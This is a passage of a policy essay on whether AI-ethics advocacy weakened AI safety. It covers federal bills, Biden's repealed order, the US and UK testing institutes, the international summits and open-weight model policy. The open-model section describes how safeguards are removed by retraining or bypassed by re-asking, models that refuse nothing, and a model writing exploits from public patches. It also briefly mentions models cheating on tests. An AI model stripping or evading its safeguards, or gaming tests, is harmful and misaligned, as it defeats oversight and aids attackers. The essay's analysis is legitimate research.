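The objections also improved the bill. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, says that advice from researchers, experts and civil society advocates led to a better bill (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill's preemption of state laws is close to the exchange Bullock suggested, in which states give up only the powers that the federal law takes over.

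The duties are also more detailed. Every year, an independent auditor would check whether a large developer was following its own safety plan. The largest companies would also need licensed assessors to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. If an assessor found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce would have to be notified within 72 hours and could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

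Under the bill, assessors would treat safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expected its model to cure diseases and make the country rich could argue that these benefits justified a considerable chance of disaster, and an assessor might agree. Delaying the assessments would raise risk only if they would have led companies to fix problems that those companies would otherwise have ignored.

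Despite the opposition, the sponsors needed only seven weeks to turn the draft into the FRONTIER Act. The bill then waited for the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, and called Congress "a frustratingly slow process". He had already divided most of the original draft into 11 other bills, because a single bill would have had to pass through up to eight committees.

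The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write its rules, and developers have at least a year after enactment before their first compliance audit. Even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, as Obernolte's timetable envisaged, that audit could have waited until December 2027.

Democrats won both chambers in November, and Trahan is now rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Besides the federal floor, her version would require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Loss of control is most worrying in that situation, so a later law might reduce existential risk more than the one Congress could have passed in 2026. But the bill might also lose the Republican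 support it needs to become law while Trump is president.

A critic could fairly say that groups defending state power have made a quick federal bargain harder. Butler himself seems to want strong federal rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that, at a discussion on 1 December, he said Congress should match the strongest protections that states have passed. Neither he nor Fiefia, a fellow panelist, expected Congress to pass a comprehensive law within a year. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his frontier bill in Utah, where legislators are considering mandatory audits that Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte introduced it, would have stopped.

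## Did linking fairness with safety weaken the public bodies that test advanced AI?

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which he could do without Congress. The order dealt with both discrimination and frontier models. Someone who blames the ethics community for the loss could argue that because Biden had put civil rights and catastrophic risk in the same order, Republicans who turned against diversity programmes also turned against safety rules and the public bodies that test advanced AI.

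Nobody seems to have made this argument at length, but several writers have described parts of it. According to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024), "AI safety" originally referred to researchers' fear that an advanced system would develop goals hostile to humanity. After ChatGPT appeared, companies added filters to reduce false, biased and hateful output, which people also called safety measures. When excessive filtering resulted in pictures of America's founders as Black, many conservatives took this as proof that the technology was "woke".

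An April 2024 article in The Federalist, a conservative magazine, connected this complaint to Biden. It objected to attempts to censor AI "in the name of 'safety'" and said Google researchers had cited Biden's order when describing the standards behind their Gemini model.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, offers a different explanation. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, he writes that AI safety already has a reputation as Biden-era technology regulation. If that reputation is the problem, a Biden order that never mentioned fairness would have had the same problem. But safety advocates may have had conservative support to lose. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI "doomers" are more at home on the political right than on the left.

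### Biden's order and its repeal

*Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023) listed discrimination, bias, disinformation, the displacement of workers and risks to national security in one sentence of its opening, but it set out the duties in separate sections. Section 4 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. It required any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. Section 7 covered civil rights, including discrimination in housing and criminal justice. Trump revoked the whole order, though he could have revoked Section 7 and kept Section 4.

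The 2024 Republican platform, quoted in The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026), called for repealing the order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "radical left-wing ideas" on AI. The second reason supports the claim that including fairness made the whole order a target for repeal.

Trump's orders support it too, though less directly. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that Trump revoked Biden's order through a general order rescinding "harmful" actions. That order cancelled 78 actions, and its preamble attacked diversity programmes throughout government without discussing AI. Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", but its title and purpose were about removing barriers to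 American leadership. According to Brookings, Trump later said that Biden's focus on equity meant "the end of your [AI] development".

None of these documents singles out the duty to report on frontier models, but Republicans had attacked that duty separately. At a House subcommittee hearing in March 2024 called "White House Overreach on AI", Republicans and their witnesses objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. That July Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, said that rich AI entrepreneurs were exaggerating the dangers of their products. Transformer quotes him dismissing existential dangers as "all theoretical". Removing every mention of race and sex from Biden's order would not have answered either objection.

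Cruz made his remark while the committee was considering a bill to make the US AI Safety Institute permanent in law. The Biden administration had created the institute to test advanced models and housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. MeriTalk reports that Cruz called it "a radical AI Safety Institute" run by White House officials and big technology companies. He also complained that NIST's guidance on generative AI listed the amplification of historical biases as a risk.

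The committee adopted an amendment from Cruz against equity requirements in federal AI guidance, then approved the bill on a voice vote. Three of the bill's sponsors were Republicans. The same day, the committee's Republicans voted to rescind Biden's order and lost, 14–12, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). Some Republicans therefore wanted to end the order but keep the institute. The full Senate never voted on the bill, so the institute still had no law protecting it when Trump took office.

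Another possible explanation for the repeal is Trump's choice of advisers. Fortune (2025) argues that the worldview in Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* displaced both the ethics and the safety camps from Washington. Andreessen had attacked both camps and would have opposed rules for frontier AI whether or not they came with fairness rules.

In June 2026 Trump signed another order on advanced AI, Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service finds some of its tasks similar to those in Biden's order. Trump's order gives the government early access to frontier models only if developers agree, and it does not require licenses. By then nobody in the administration was trying to promote equity in AI, and Trump still chose a voluntary scheme. That weakens the claim that a 2023 order limited to frontier models would have kept its compulsory reporting.

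The loss of this reporting duty is the most plausible way the repeal raised existential risk. Under the duty, federal officials could have learned that a company was training an unusually large model before the training finished. SB 53 has since replaced some of what Biden's order required, but it doesn't make developers announce a training run in advance. It is uncertain how much the federal duty would have achieved, because the Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but had not completed it when Trump took office.

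### Who wanted the two subjects joined

Civil rights groups had asked the Biden administration to make its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights binding on federal agencies, and many applauded the protections in the 2023 order. They wanted rules against discrimination, but not necessarily under the heading of safety, and at least one prominent advocate warned against putting them there.

Brian Chen is policy director at Data & Society, which had signed the 2023 brief on general-purpose AI. Two weeks after Biden issued his order, Chen (2023) urged people who cared about present harms to "resist the broad political banner" in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*. He thought politicians were eager to join the two sides because governing requires them to bring rival interest groups together, and both could accept the slogan "safe AI". His example was a speech by Vice President Kamala Harris on 1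 November 2023, which included threats to humanity as a whole and to vulnerable groups in a "full spectrum of AI risk".

Chen feared that the combination would weaken the ethics community's demands, not that it would harm work on extinction risk. He drew a comparison from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, who argues that when the Truman administration promised Black Americans a "right to safety", it defined the problem as lawless violence. In her account, reformers then focused on making the police more professional, which helped legitimise the violence that police committed lawfully. Chen expected something similar with AI. Advocates who wanted to challenge surveillance and the treatment of workers would get audits and technical standards, while the companies' business model stayed the same.

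He was one advocate, and others were happier with the order. But politicians had combined fairness with safety long before the ethics and safety communities quarrelled in public. Before the pandemic, leaders of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, listed safety alongside "gender and other biases" in a statement quoted by Lawfare. Safety groups also accepted the combination when they supported Biden's order in 2023. If combining them was a mistake, the White House made it with the approval of both communities.

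Fairness and safety could also be separated. Michigan Public (2025) reported in July that the White House planned to remove Biden-era references to diversity and similar subjects from federal guidelines on AI safety, rather than abolish the guidelines. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* finds that the term "AI safety" and its diversity-related topics have been contentious since 2025, while some other safety topics keep broad bipartisan support.

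### The American testing centre

In early 2025, before officials under Trump renamed the institute, NIST rewrote its terms for working with outside researchers. AP's *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (2025) reports that NIST deleted "AI fairness", "safety" and "responsible AI", and told scientists to focus on "reducing ideological bias". This is the best evidence that officials saw safety and fairness as parts of the same discredited programme.

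In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His department criticized "censorship and regulations" imposed under the guise of national security, in an announcement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. The word "censorship" echoes the conservative complaint about biased chatbots. But the new centre kept the job of testing models for national security risks. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

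The centre has since changed its name again. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and has ordered the government to use it, so CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NASA was hurrying to obey the order in October 2026, according to *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026). The table compares CAISSI with the institute it replaced.

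| | US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISSI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $10 million | About $10 million |
| Director | Elizabeth Kelly | No permanent director |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements, extended to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Named priorities for risk testing | Risks to national security and public safety | Cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons |
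| Published evaluations | Yes, including joint tests with Britain | Largely stopped in mid-2026 |
| Basis in its own statute | None | None |

The budget figures don't suggest that the testing body was punished for its link with fairness. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki and so a weak source, gives the institute's initial budget as $10 million. Congress allocated the same amount to CAISI, its successor, for 2026, according to ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts funding for the centre's operations at $15 million, which may include money from elsewhere in NIST, and still considers it too small. The testing body has had little money under both Biden and Trump, even though there are now more models to test and they can do much more.

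Some of Trump's officials have asked for more money for CAISI. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, told a House hearing that it could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). NIST planned to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal 2027. Officials would be unlikely to propose more than doubling the centre's funding if they regarded it as a leftover from a diversity programme.

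No comparable staff numbers appear to be public, but the centre has lost staff and its leadership has been unstable. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026), the administration hired and fired one director within days in April. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also run the centre.

CAISI's testing work grew in the meantime. In May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Companies provide this access voluntarily, as they did under Biden, and neither version of the body has had the power to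 demand a model or block its release.

In October 2026 the centre's partnership with Scale AI, which began under the centre's old name, produced DualChem, a test of 600 questions about chemistry that someone could use for good or bad purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, while the best managed about 67%. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered. A safety researcher would want a public body to do this kind of work, and it continued despite the attack on fairness.

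Work on fairness did not continue in the same form. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties, and none of them covers discrimination. In May 2026 NIST also removed "safety" from the name of a consortium of about 280 organisations that advises it on measuring AI. The consortium has six new groups. The one with "bias" in its title will help intelligence analysts use language models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. Another works on chemical and biological security.

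The safety community suffered a loss as well. The centre's duties direct it to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and they don't mention loss of control. They include looking for covert, malicious behaviour, but only in systems from America's adversaries. The centre can still study related problems, and its research blog has covered models that cheat on tests. But a remit limited to demonstrable risks gives officials a reason to neglect a catastrophe that has never happened. That limit resembles Cruz's complaint about theoretical dangers more than it resembles the campaign against diversity programmes.

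Secrecy has recently damaged the centre's public role more than anything else. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, amid a dispute over national security (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, questioned the White House about it that month (Office of Senator Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). The halt can't have been complete, because the centre's website still carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June.

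In October the White House planned to bring three of the centre's senior officials under its direct supervision. An official cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. On his account, the policy that kept test results from the public also hurt the causes that ethics groups care about, so it would be strange to blame those groups for it.

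### The British institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study the most advanced models. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. His department said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes like fraud and child abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also announced a team that would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI.

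The government took this step less than a month after Trump returned to office, while it was courting American technology companies. It may have wanted to avoid the associations the word "safety" had acquired in Washington. If so, the American argument about fairness influenced a British institution.

But the change took away little that matters for existential risk. Bias had been a small part of an institute built around frontier models, and the government kept the institute's technical staff and agreements with developers. After publicly dropping fairness, the institute was still far better funded than its American counterpart. According to AP, the American centre's $10 million is about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year. The government funded the institute because it wanted Britain to be a leader in testing AI,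 and that motive did not depend on what the institute said about bias.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Ethics groups came closest to asking for a broader safety agenda at the international AI summits. The British government invited governments, companies and researchers to a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss frontier risks. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Prime Minister Rishi Sunak an open letter that called the summit "a missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns to give communities a say over data, organised the letter. Amnesty International and Mozilla were among those who signed.

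The letter criticised the summit as a closed event, dominated by the companies that make frontier models and preoccupied with remote existential risks. It said that AI was already affecting people's jobs, credit and treatment by the police, and that the affected workers and communities had been left out. It called for a wider agenda and more participants, but did not ask Sunak to stop testing dangerous models.

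They had little visible effect on that summit, and the open letter didn't prevent the agreements made there or afterward. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union mentioned fairness, bias and privacy, but focused mostly on frontier models and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. Governments also agreed to form a network of safety institutes with members from ten countries and the European Union, according to the Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*.

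The agenda changed when France became the host. President Macron called the February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit and gave it five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Several of these matched the letter's demands. The final statement referred to "inclusive and sustainable" AI and contained much less about catastrophe than the Bletchley Declaration. For a critic, this is better evidence than anything in the American record, because ethics groups had asked for a broader summit, and the result gave less attention to frontier risks.

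But Macron had other reasons to choose a broader agenda. He used the summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and his government had already resisted binding EU rules for general-purpose models. He was trying to attract data centres and promote Mistral, and had no wish to host another meeting about whether AI might cause human extinction. He could adopt the parts of the ethics agenda that cost French companies little, such as accessibility and sustainability, and leave out the enforceable rules that ethics groups wanted.

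The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security, which is close to a safety advocate's objection. Vance, who spoke for the United States, demanded AI free of ideological bias, but he also said that he had not come to talk about AI safety and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. A statement that dropped inclusion and kept Bletchley's warnings would have been no more welcome to him.

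India followed in February 2026 with the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, organised around "People, Planet and Progress". "Safe and Trusted AI" was one of seven working themes. The others included skills, science, economic growth and access to computing. India wanted investment, and it wanted poorer countries to have a share in a technology that a few American and Chinese companies control. Ethics advocates have long made the second demand, but India's government would have had good reason to make it even if they had not written to Sunak in 2023.

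## Has support for open models made dangerous capabilities harder to contain?

Publishing a model's weights is the most direct way to spread AI beyond a few companies. Mozilla used the Bletchley summit to argue for it, releasing the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* on 31 October 2023, the day before the summit opened. Signatories included Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The statement concedes that people can abuse openly available models, but says the same is true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It calls the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

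Three years later, anyone can download models that are only months behind the best closed ones. A critic could argue that Mozilla, Hugging Face and like-minded scholars helped keep such releases legal, so if an open model proves capable of helping with mass killing, nobody will be able to withdraw it. These advocates wanted open release and governments have allowed it, but it is harder to show that the advocacy was the reason.

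### Why a release is permanent

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A company that keeps them on its own servers can monitor how people use the model, ban a customer, add a filter or withdraw the model. Once the company publishes the weights, it can ask websites to stop offering them. But *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that it can't revoke the copies people already have, and those people can pass them on. Meta faced this problem in March 2023, when somebody leaked the weights of its first LLaMA model, which it had meant only for approved researchers.

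The developer also loses most of its safeguards. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. Companies also run separate programs that catch dangerous requests, but people who run their own copy can leave these out. CAISI (2026), the American testing centre, notes in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that people who host an open model can get round its safeguards, however well it resists trick prompts. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) met little resistance when it tested two Chinese open models. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again.

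Closed models carry risks too. Thieves can steal the weights, and customers can sometimes get past the safeguards or remove them through retraining services that some companies offer. But a developer that learns of such a problem can still respond.

Irreversible mistakes matter more for existential risk than for most other harms. If a published model could guide a small group through making a pandemic virus, its developer could not take that ability back. If a published model acted dangerously by itself, nobody could be sure of shutting down every copy.

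### The case for holding some models back

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made an influential safety case for restriction in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that open release had done more good than harm for most software and AI. But they argued that some highly capable models, likely to arrive soon, might be dangerous enough that releasing them openly would do more harm than good, and that developers should not publish those models' weights, at least initially. They suggested other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as giving outside researchers supervised access. Co-author Abhishek Gupta belonged to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, so support for restriction extended beyond the safety community.

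The argument has since turned more towards who should test a model before release. In a July 2026 post on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei wrote that the company wanted safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and was not asking for a ban on open-weight models. One of his worries is that a capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years to make and distribute.

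Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap open models threaten that business. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI have privately lobbied for limits on Chinese open models. This commercial interest is a reason to check Amodei's argument about biology, but it doesn't refute the argument.

### The case for openness

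Supporters of openness say they are making the world safer too, and they are at least partly right. AISI warns about open models, but some of its own safety research requires access to weights. Researchers need weights to study how a model works internally, and to repeat an experiment after a company has retired the model they used.

Kapoor and colleagues add that outsiders, including people from the groups a technology harms most, often find faults that developers miss. One of their examples is *Gender Shades*, but Buolamwini and Gebru did that study on commercial systems without access to the weights, so some kinds of scrutiny don't depend on open release.

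Much of the research that needs model weights doesn't need those of the most capable model. If a rule held back only a few of the strongest models, researchers could still use all the others, but they couldn't independently study behaviour that appears only in the strongest.

Openness might also stop a few companies from becoming too powerful. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it may do for every user, while people with an open model can set their own limits. This matters for existential risk because a government or company with sole control of a vastly superior AI might be able to make its rule permanent. Rivals with capable open models would make that harder.

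In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting access to powerful AI can make society less safe. They distinguish nonproliferation, which tries to keep such AI in few hands, from resilience, which strengthens society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents. Training a model of any given capability gets cheaper over time, so nonproliferation requires increasingly intrusive enforcement. If only a few companies may build these models, a fault in one affects everyone who depends on it. Fewer people also get to study the models and practise defending against them, so society will be less prepared if the restrictions fail.

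This argument is persuasive where defenders can act quickly. For example, a company that finds a flaw in its software can often fix it within days. The argument is much weaker for a new virus, since people would have to develop, make and distribute a vaccine while others were dying. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, which would leave plenty of time to build defences. If they are wrong about the pace, those defences may not be ready in time.

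### Ethics scholars who distrust "open" AI

Other scholars close to the ethics community doubt that open models do much to reduce corporate power. In *Open (For Business)* (2023), David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that companies use the word "open" loosely and to their own advantage. West helps run AI Now, which Whittaker co-founded before she became president of the messaging service Signal.

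They point out that a company may publish a model's weights while keeping its training data secret. Even if it published everything, few people could afford the chips, data and labour needed to build a competing model. The company also benefits when outside developers improve software that fits its products, and it can use its reputation for openness to ask for lighter regulation. Kapoor and colleagues cite this work when they concede that open models are unlikely to reduce the dominance of the companies that supply chips and computing power.

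If Widder, West and Whittaker are right, publishing weights could spread dangerous capabilities widely without spreading much power. They did not draw that conclusion, and their paper does not call for restricting open models on safety grounds. But some of the ethics community's best-known members regard support for open models as a business strategy, so a critic can't describe it as the whole community's position.

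### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues wanted people to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models or existing tools such as web search. The 25 authors include academics and staff of Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Mozilla's AI company and Meta. They divided the assessment into six steps and applied it to several kinds of misuse. The table gives their assessment, as of early 2024, of using AI to find flaws in software.

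| Step | What to ask | Answer for software flaws in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who might do what? | Lone hackers, small groups or states could use a model to find flaws they can exploit. |
| 2. Existing risk | How serious is the threat without open models? | Attackers already have automated tools, and need to find only one flaw. |
| 3. Existing defences | What protects people now? | Defenders use several layers of security, search for flaws themselves and pay outsiders to report them. |
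| 4. Marginal risk | What do open models add? | The authors knew of no attacker who had used one successfully. A closed developer might also struggle to tell attackers from legitimate testers. |
| 5. Ease of defence | Can people defend against the addition? | Defenders can use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems. |
| 6. Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | Defenders keep better tools and invest in using them, and improving models don't dramatically favour attackers. |

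They concluded that the marginal risk was low. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, where open models had already done clear harm and defence was difficult. They also applied the steps to seven earlier studies and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyberattacks. They stressed that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger but doesn't by itself show that open models add to it.

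The answer at step 4 now needs revising. *Open-weight models*, a page of research summaries from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, a newer model from the company that made GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox, Mozilla's own browser, into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

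The test shows that an open model can do useful work for an attacker, and Kapoor and colleagues had no such evidence in 2024. It doesn't show that criminals are using models this way. Exploiting a flaw that someone else has already found and fixed is also a different threat from finding a new one, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against treating all cyber threats alike. Skilled people could write such attacks before AI, so a full assessment would compare the resources needed with and without it.

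Step 5 is still somewhat reassuring, because browser makers can deliver fixes sooner and defenders do use open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, although people disagree about what this shows.

The framework leaves out much of what worries the safety community. Kapoor and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not consider "speculative AI takeover scenarios", and they acknowledge that the six steps can't account for risks nobody has thought of. Also, if people compare each new open model only with existing tools, including the previous open model, each release may add little risk even though a long series of them adds a lot.

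### How far open models lag

The sixth step in the table assumes that defenders keep better tools than attackers, which is more likely while the strongest models remain closed. Open models lag behind closed ones, and AISI calls this lag preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models before similar capabilities become available without safeguards.

AISI measured the lag by finding which earlier closed models performed about as well as an open one. It tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier, but got only about as far into the network as one from nearly seven months earlier. The network had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show what the model could do to a well-protected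 company. But AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

Other groups have compared the general ability of open and closed models. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which the best open models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May. In July it found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to a closed model from December 2025 in general ability and to one from February 2026 in cybersecurity.

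| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
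| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The differences are partly due to the choice of tests. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, notes that CAISI uses some tests that others don't, including a private one, and that both CAISI and Epoch AI run models in simpler software than people normally use.

The groups also disagree on the trend. AISI found the cybersecurity lag shorter than the 6–10 months it had measured through most of 2025, while Epoch AI found that the lag in general ability had grown slightly since October 2025. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that showed some of the largest advances in cybersecurity AISI had seen.

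All the estimates are under a year, which may be enough time to fix important software but is very little time to prepare for a new pathogen. AISI says its findings can't be extended to other capabilities, so a short lag in cybersecurity doesn't show that open models are equally close to helping someone make a biological weapon.

### Safeguards that survive retraining

If safeguards could survive retraining, developers could publish a model's weights without giving everyone its most dangerous abilities. Early attempts to build such safeguards were fragile. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, 2024) showed that small changes to an attack could defeat defences whose creators had reported success.

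A more promising method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing material related to biological threats from the training data of several small models. They then tried to add the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text on the subject. The models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

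But the models could still use dangerous information when someone included it in a prompt, so a model connected to a search engine might recover some of what its developer had left out. The method also suits biology better than cybersecurity, because repairing software requires much of the knowledge that an attacker would want.

EleutherAI had joined Mozilla and Hugging Face in objecting to SB 1047, a frontier safety bill, but it also helped develop one of the better safeguards for open models. Developers still have to choose to use such safeguards. The Next Web reports that when the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cybersecurity and on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses, the model refused nothing.

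### Did the advocates change policy?

Biden's 2023 executive order asked the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open models. In March 2024 Mozilla (2024) published a joint letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, urging the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in considering whether to regulate open models. That July, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

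The NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues had recommended five months earlier. This is the best evidence that scholars close to the ethics community influenced American policy on open models. But publishing weights was already legal, and the report left the law as it was. Even if the NTIA had recommended restrictions, Biden's officials would have had less than six months to impose them before Trump took office. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan then encouraged open models, although his administration had no sympathy for the ethics community.

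In July 2023, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Creative Commons and others asked EU legislators to ease the AI Act's requirements for open-source developers. The final act exempts developers of open general-purpose models from some documentation requirements, but not if their models pose systemic risk. Developers of those models must still test them. The French government and Mistral also wanted lighter rules, so advocates weren't solely responsible for the exemption.

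The act's computing threshold matters more than the exemption. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a leading Chinese open model of early 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, a little over half the act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate smaller models, but unless it does, the testing duties do not apply to a model of that size, whether open or closed. Removing the open-source exemption would therefore not require anyone to test it.

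In 2026 the American government again considered how to treat open models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Its near-frontier performance at a much lower price prompted American companies to defend open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Their open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), warned against "premature restrictions". Its 25 original signatories included Mozilla and Hugging Face, as well as Microsoft, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Palantir. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

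Two days later, the White House told AI companies that its new voluntary testing programme would not cover open models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* cites unnamed people familiar with the matter and doesn't say that the letter caused the decision. If the letter did cause it, Nvidia and Microsoft probably mattered more than Mozilla. The administration also had its own objections to regulation. That same week, its national cyber director said that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development and innovation".

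The government can still test open models after release, because it can download them like anyone else. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after Z.ai published it, too late to stop the release if the results had been alarming.

### The companies that released the models

Advocates can defend open release, but open models depend on someone paying to train them. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing cost of training Meta's Llama 2 models at about $6 million at 2024 prices, and frontier models now cost far more. Meta published Llama's weights as part of its own business strategy, not because ethics groups persuaded it to. Those groups also could not make Meta publish the weights of Muse Spark, which it kept private when it launched the model in April 2026.

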